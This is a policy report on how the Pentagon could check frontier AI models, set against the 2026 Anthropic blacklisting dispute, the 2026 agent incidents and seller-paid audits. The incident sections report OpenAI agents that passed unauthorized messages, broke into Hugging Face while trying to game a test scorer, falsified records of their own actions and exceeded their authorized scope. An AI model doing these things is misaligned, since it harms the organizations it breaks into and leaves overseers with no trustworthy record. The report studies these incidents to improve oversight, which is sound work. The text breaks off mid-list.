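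These objections are weaker if evaluators can inspect the weights without holding a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send programs to run on the developer's machines, which would return results but not the weights. The evaluators could first practice on a mock model. Some results could still allow an evaluator to reconstruct parts of the model, so the two sides would need someone to settle disputes over particular requests. Alternatively, evaluators could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors could pose less risk of leaks than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to hire.

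Unlike most auditors, military evaluators may have test questions that are secret. A developer that hosts the inspection could see what the Pentagon worries about, and its staff may not have clearances. The Pentagon could avoid this by inspecting the copy of the model that a cloud company already runs on a classified network. The developer would approve the types of program that evaluators may run there, and the cloud company would check that no weights leave the machine. Fine-tuning could work the same way if evaluators trained a temporary copy and deleted it after the test.

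## The Anthropic dispute: who can see, change or stop a deployed model

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to state who controls a model once it runs on a classified network. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the most detailed account in her August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

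### From classified work to a blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

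In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth extended that demand to every AI contract in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude.

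On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to bar contractors from dealing with the company.

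Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin suspended the designation and both bans |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The judges declined to suspend the designation |
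| August 27 | San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

The last two rulings can both remain in force because they concern different laws. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the rest of the government may still buy it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

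Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

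### What Anthropic could do to a running model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He feared that Claude could stop during an operation because Anthropic believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. In a March 17 court declaration, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

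Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work answered in sworn declarations. The table compares their account with the Pentagon's position.

| Could Anthropic do this on a classified system? | Anthropic's sworn account | The Pentagon's position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how the military uses Claude | No. It cannot see the prompts. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores | Offered no contrary evidence |
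| Update the model | No. It would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and approves | Feared that a replacement could be "poisoned" |
| Enforce its two restrictions | No. They are contract terms, and it has no technical means to enforce them | Feared that Anthropic would secretly build its own policies into a future model |
| Switch the model off | No | Claimed this on March 17 and dropped it within a week |

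At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed Claude. He conceded that the government had no evidence the company could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, but said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global. By August the government had not claimed that the audit had found any tampering. It had also told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

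Anthropic's staff had an obvious interest in giving this account. But the Pentagon and its contractors operate the networks, so they were well placed to contradict it, and they had a strong reason to. They did not, which makes the account more credible than an ordinary company statement.

But the account applies only to Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards around its models on classified networks and can update them. By the companies' descriptions, OpenAI can do more to a running system than Anthropic could. The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the same day it blacklisted Anthropic.

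A model can also refuse a user's request without anyone having changed it or shut it off. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious. But to an officer who needs an answer during an operation, a refusal could look much like a shutdown. The Pentagon can look for such refusals before deployment by testing the model on the tasks it will do.

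### What the Pentagon could check

The Pentagon was more worried about the next version of Claude. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behavior before delivering it, regardless of what the contract allowed.

According to Anthropic's declarations, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into service. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The government's lawyers relied on the same description in their arguments. It is one of the fullest public accounts of how the Pentagon tests a frontier model, and it comes from the company that sells the model. Lin's summary does not include how many prompts the testers used, what counted as a pass, or what they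 found.

Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. It could have pointed out that testers who only send prompts cannot rule out a hidden trigger, and that even specialists with the weights can miss one. But this problem affects every developer's models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single the company out.

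Some of the Pentagon's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The Justice Department also told Lin's court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If Anthropic were likely to poison a model, code written by that model would be an obvious way for a flaw to reach the military.

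The Pentagon's process for assessing the risk was also weak. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the assessment. Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, while Michael was still negotiating with the company. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. Even so, an official in the middle of a contract dispute was a poor choice to judge whether the other side was dangerous, much as the Army was a poor judge of the Sergeant York after ordering it.

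### Trust and the limits on use

The Pentagon argued that a buyer that cannot inspect a model must be able to trust its maker. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges seemed to agree at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If he is right, a good record with this year's model is limited evidence about the next one.

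Distrust is a sound reason to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepted this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which opens by denying that the case is about forcing the Pentagon to do business with it. But if Anthropic had agreed on February 27 to allow all lawful uses, as the Pentagon demanded, the military would have had fewer contractual limits and no better means of inspecting the model. Access to the weights or to Anthropic's test records would have done more to reduce the military's need to trust Anthropic.

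The Pentagon also argued that no company should set policy above the law. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can replace the officials who set the rules for surveillance and weapons but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

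Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, swore that it had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

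In defending Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

The limit on surveillance had more to do with policy. Anthropic's main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the product. The company said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Lin's order quotes Anthropic's explanations for both limits, but no error rates or test results.

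#### How the courts treated these arguments

Lin ruled that the Pentagon's distrust did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law she applied covers an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read it as targeting covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a developer should limit that use. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

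Katsas and Rao applied the other law, which includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, they read this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, the Pentagon did not need to show a bad motive, and the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Katsas pointed to Anthropic's statement that it encodes restrictions into Claude. He concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized and necessary.

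Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading could apply far beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition is advocacy, and later courts could limit the ruling to cases like this one, where the supplier and the Pentagon were also openly disputing what the contract allowed.

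### Whether the penalty discourages candor

If Anthropic suffered for stating what Claude could not safely do, other developers may decide to tell the Pentagon less about their own models.

There is good evidence that the government punished Anthropic partly for what it said in public. Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level rose. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

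Opponents have also used Anthropic's candor against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threats from frontier AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. Katsas also relied on Anthropic's account of how it restricts Claude. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude from his opinion that describing safeguards in less detail is safer.

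No developer is known to have withheld a safety finding because of the dispute, so that part of the argument is an inference. The September 2026 system cards are some evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both still published unfavorable results about their own models. But Lin's injunction had shielded Anthropic from much of the penalty since March. Developers would also be more likely to withhold findings in private talks about a particular military use, where outsiders would not notice the omission.

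The main reply is that use restrictions differ from safety findings. If a developer tells the Pentagon that its model misidentified 4% of vehicles in a test, the Pentagon can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. A developer that forbids the military to use the model for targeting has made the decision itself. On this view, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for a refusal, and a developer that reports faults and leaves the choice to the military need not fear punishment.

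Some evidence supports this. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable three days before he acted against the company. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit describes Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. In its own petition, Anthropic warns that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026), which is a different danger from being punished for reporting a fault.

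The government's lawyers went further and argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The distinction works well for the surveillance limit, which rested mostly on Anthropic's view of what the law should be. It works less well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic said it restricted the use because the model was unreliable. A refusal can also be informative, because a company that gives up business over a limit probably believes in it. But without test results, the Pentagon could not tell whether Claude would fail at the task once in ten attempts or once in a million, or whether the next version would be good enough.

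The Pentagon could get better evidence by asking each developer for reliability data on a specific use before discussing whether the license would permit it, and by agreeing in writing that a poor result would count only against that use. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could have shown why it thought Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have tested the claim.

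## What developers disclosed after the 2026 incidents, and how soon

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered or probed computer systems without permission, in some cases during the developers' own security tests. The dates of these incidents help show how long a developer can take to notice that its model has misbehaved, and then to tell anyone.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | Who found it |
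|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Google's case | May | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | Unclear |
| Unauthorized messages between agents at OpenAI | From May 12 | Late May, by one team | OpenAI was the affected party | August 5 | OpenAI staff |
| Entry to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
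| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Probing of US government sites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Late September | OpenAI disclosed it |

When OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. But about eight weeks earlier, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI took longer to report the entry in the Medicare case. It learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten days later and 84 days after the entry itself.

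The public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach and Google's case at least three months after each happened. Either company may have told the affected organizations sooner.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave its account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

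OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to see the problem before then. The first sighting was in late May. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the server, responders found that it was under unauthorized administrator control and shut it down. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

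According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or understand its importance. If a Pentagon official had asked them on July 7 whether any model was communicating without permission, they could have sincerely said no. An official with access to the June alert would have known that answer was wrong. In its agreements, the Pentagon asks developers to forecast the risks of future models, but OpenAI's leaders lacked facts about a current one.

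Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

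OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, prompted by another alert, OpenAI discovered that agents were attacking its internal network. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 the two companies compared what they knew.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although it wrote "could have" in the technical report.

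OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

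### What METR and Redwood could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

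| Subject | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|
| Agents' messages, July 8–13 | Read more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' actions and reasoning, July 7–13 | Read about 1,300 transcripts |
| The main model involved | Could not run it |
| OpenAI's computer systems | Could request data, but not search for it themselves |
| Unauthorized messages during training in May and June | Out of scope |
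| The attack on OpenAI's own network after July 13 | Out of scope |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs work | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in a private version for OpenAI. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

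The investigators originally planned to visit for two days. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, but the episode also shows that a short inspection can miss a lot when the developer chooses the records.

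#### What they added

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. They already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have received credit for breaking into software when it hadn't. Developers use such tests to decide how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, so a defense buyer should ask how the scorer distinguishes real successes from false ones.

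The Pentagon could include some impossible tasks in its own tests. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model, and METR says many of the test's tasks are impossible. If a model appeared to solve a task that testers knew was impossible, they would know something was wrong with the score. But they would have to keep the model well contained, because impossible tasks helped drive the agents' behavior in July.

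METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The examples it found were small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's blog post does not mention this finding. The finding would matter after a military accident because investigators would rely on the same kind of record. The Pentagon could keep its own record of an agent's actions on a system the agent cannot reach.

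#### How far to trust the investigation

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. They checked what they could by hand, but a buyer should treat the detailed accounts of agents' motives with some caution.

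METR refused a fee, but it was not fully independent of the company it was investigating, because it needs developers to keep inviting it back. It says it knew the report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions.

One reader on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR itself had argued in July for investigations that also trace misbehavior to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address them. It thought such investigations could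 take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI's lawyers had hired, helped validate key findings. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI and its advisers to learn what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

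### The case for developers' own tests

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September. This is some of the best evidence that a developer will act on its own results, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release the model. The Pentagon could have found the same fault only if it had received the model early and run similar tests.

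Companies have also published facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. For example, Hugging Face had no way to know that OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue on June 27. Anthropic disclosed three breaches in its own name, and OpenAI disclosed the probing of government sites while it was under investigation over the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of candor. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's server in traces of the attack, so they might soon have identified the company themselves.

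OpenAI also revised its initial disclosure. Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later disclosed the use of four accounts on outside services and said that Astra was not involved. In August, OpenAI reported that another unreleased model from the same family as Astra had regained administrator access to the internal server on July 19. Both statements can be true because OpenAI had trained the two models differently in their later stages, but an official about to buy Astra would still have wanted to know about the related model.

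Disclosure has had legal consequences for OpenAI. In August a group of states sent the company a letter demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in. Alabama then opened an investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general sued over the company's testing practices on November 16, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. The states may have good cases, but their actions, like the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, give developers a reason to disclose less.

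OpenAI also had sales to protect. A week after it admitted its role, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

### What a defense customer would have learned, and when

The Pentagon was considering an OpenAI product throughout this period. On August 31, five days after OpenAI's technical report, the Pentagon opened ChatGPT Mil to users of GenAI.mil. Tucker wrote in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the approval followed months of security testing.

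An official who relied on public information would have learned the following by launch day:

- **July 16:** an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** the agent was OpenAI's.
- **July 30:** Anthropic's models had breached three organizations.
- **August 5:** OpenAI's agents had been communicating without permission for months before the attack, as OpenAI staff explained at a security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, covered the talk.
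- **August 26:** OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June.

The official would probably not have known about the Medicare portal. OpenAI knew by the end of August that its agents had entered a close US ally's system, but did not tell that ally until ten days after the launch. News that agents had probed US government sites came even later. OpenAI may have told the Pentagon privately about either case.

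The Pentagon could still reasonably have approved ChatGPT Mil. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards, and most were versions of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a test that OpenAI created afterwards, adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around it. ChatGPT Mil also began with chat, files and office work, which give a model less opportunity to do harm than a hacking exercise does.

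But that result makes the safeguards more important, and the military's version may have different safeguards. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. That approval provides little evidence about how a model behaves, because a system can protect its data well while the model running on it oversteps its instructions.

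#### Whether anyone had to tell the Pentagon

The passages of the 2025 agreements that The Intercept quoted contain no duty to report incidents, though the redacted pages may. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Other transaction agreements include that clause only if both sides agree to it. Even then, it mainly covers incidents that affect defense information or the systems that hold it. OpenAI says the July events did not affect customer data, so it could probably have argued that the clause did not apply.

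The Pentagon's public statements do not establish what it knew. In June, before the break-in, Emil Michael said that AI companies had an obligation to safeguard models that others could turn into weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. At the August launch, an official told DefenseScoop that the department was "moving at wartime speed" and wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. OpenAI's blog post mentions notifying Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised server software, but not notifying the Pentagon.

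Developers may have shared some information privately. OpenAI promised to share its technical report with "relevant government authorities". On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies and that lawmakers had criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

A second reason for the Pentagon to want early notice is that its own networks could be the next target. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts said that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could give AI agents similar ways into government networks.

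A rule requiring notice within 72 hours would help only if the contract started that period early enough. If the period had started when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into another company, notice would have been due on July 23, two days after the public announcement. If it had started when responders found agents using an internal server in ways OpenAI had not authorized, notice would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

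The earlier trigger would produce more false alarms, and OpenAI says most cheating by models involves simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers on public websites. The Pentagon could limit the duty to cases where a model gets access to a system or network that its developer meant to keep closed to it. The clause should also cover unreleased models, since a research model drove the attack on Hugging Face.

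## What happens when the seller pays for the check: factory audits in Gujarat and aircraft certification at Boeing

A developer that tests its own model, or hires a company to test it, usually earns more if the result is favorable. Sellers in many other markets are in the same position, and economists have worked out when buyers can still believe them.

### When a seller stays honest

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for Lemons*, used secondhand cars to explain how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and the other half, the "lemons", are worth $2,000, and only the owners know which is which. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so most of the remaining cars are lemons and buyers lower their offers.

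With frontier models, this is more likely to drive out careful testing than capable models. A model's abilities show in use, so a developer can charge for them. But if the developer spends an extra $20 million on safety tests that the Pentagon cannot tell from a rival's cheaper ones, it cannot raise its price to recover the money. It may still run the tests because it fears an accident or has other customers who care about safety.

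With credence goods, the seller also knows better than the buyer how much work is needed. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer interpret Darby and Karni, how a seller is tempted to cheat depends on how busy it is. A garage with idle mechanics is tempted to sell unnecessary repairs, while an overloaded one is tempted to charge for repairs it has not done. A developer rushing to release a model is more like the overloaded garage.

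In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers behave honestly if three conditions hold. The first is that customers have similar needs, and the second is that a customer who gets a diagnosis is in effect tied to that seller. The third is that the customer is protected by either liability (the work must be good enough) or verifiability (the customer can prove which work the seller did).

Suppose a light set of safety tests costs a developer $1 million and a thorough set costs $5 million, and only the developer knows which set a given military use requires. If the Pentagon can verify which set the developer ran, the developer has no reason to lie as long as it makes the same profit on both, for example by charging $2 million and $6 million. If it charged $9 million for the thorough set, it would recommend that set for everything. If the developer is liable for testing too little, a single fixed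 price works, because it has to run the thorough tests when they are necessary and gains nothing by exaggerating the need for them.

Without either protection, the developer runs the light tests and charges for the thorough ones. The Pentagon may keep buying because light tests are enough for some uses. If they are enough for 80% of uses, and a model is worth $50 million when adequately tested and nothing otherwise, the purchase is still worth $40 million on average. Heavy use of a model is therefore poor evidence that its developer tested it enough.

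| Condition for honest selling | In a Pentagon purchase of a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Customers have similar needs | Not met. Developers test for a mass market, and military uses range from memos to targeting |
| The customer is tied to the seller after a diagnosis | Partly met. The Pentagon can walk away, but a deep second opinion needs access that the developer controls |
| Liability | Doubtful. Many failures would stay hidden, and a developer could blame the military's prompts or tools for others |
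| Verifiability | Not met unless the Pentagon gets test records or can repeat the tests |

Liability is hard to enforce even for car repairs. A repaired car may break down months later for an unrelated reason, and an owner who would be fully compensated for a breakdown has less reason to look after the car. A developer could likewise argue that a military unit had used its model carelessly.

The Pentagon could use its contracts to secure verifiability, but records help only a buyer who can understand them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Records may also achieve little without penalties, since verifiability had at best a minor effect in a laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran.

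The small number of frontier developers is a limited problem because, in the theory, a single seller is as honest as several competing ones when the other conditions hold, although it keeps more of the gains from trade. The theory assumes many small customers who can only accept or refuse the posted prices, but the Pentagon is large enough to negotiate terms, including a right to test records. However, its first payments were tiny compared with the developers' revenue, and each developer it excludes, as it did Anthropic, makes it harder to threaten the others with exclusion.

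### How much a pass is worth

Suppose four out of five models are safe enough for a certain military job. An honest test passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability in light of new evidence, the chance that a model is safe after it passes is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 95%.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 such models when developers report some failures as passes.

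| What developers report | Safe models with a pass | Unsafe models with a pass | Chance that a model with a pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result honestly | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Half of all failures as passes | 780 | 120 | 87% |
| Every failure as a pass | 800 | 200 | 80% |

If developers hide every failure, the Pentagon's estimate of the chance that a model is safe stays at 80% after a pass. If they hide half, a pass raises the estimate to 87% instead of 95%, and the share of unsafe models among those with a pass more than doubles, from 5% to 13%.

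A buyer with 1,000 reports might notice that the pass rate had risen from 80% to 90%. The Pentagon buys only a handful of models, so it could not detect such a change from the reports alone.

A developer can make a pass weaker evidence of safety without lying. If it runs the test up to three times and reports the first pass, about 49% of unsafe models will pass at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. A model with a reported pass then has an 89% chance of being safe. To interpret a pass, the Pentagon would need to know how many times the developer ran the test.

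Reported failures are more reliable than reported passes. If developers hide half their failures at random, 80% of the models they report as failing are unsafe, the same share as under honest reporting. This is a good reason to take the unfavorable results in system cards seriously even while doubting the favorable ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

These reporting rates are invented, but researchers have measured real ones in a market where the seller pays for the check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

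Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

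The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 240 to the existing system and 233 to a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
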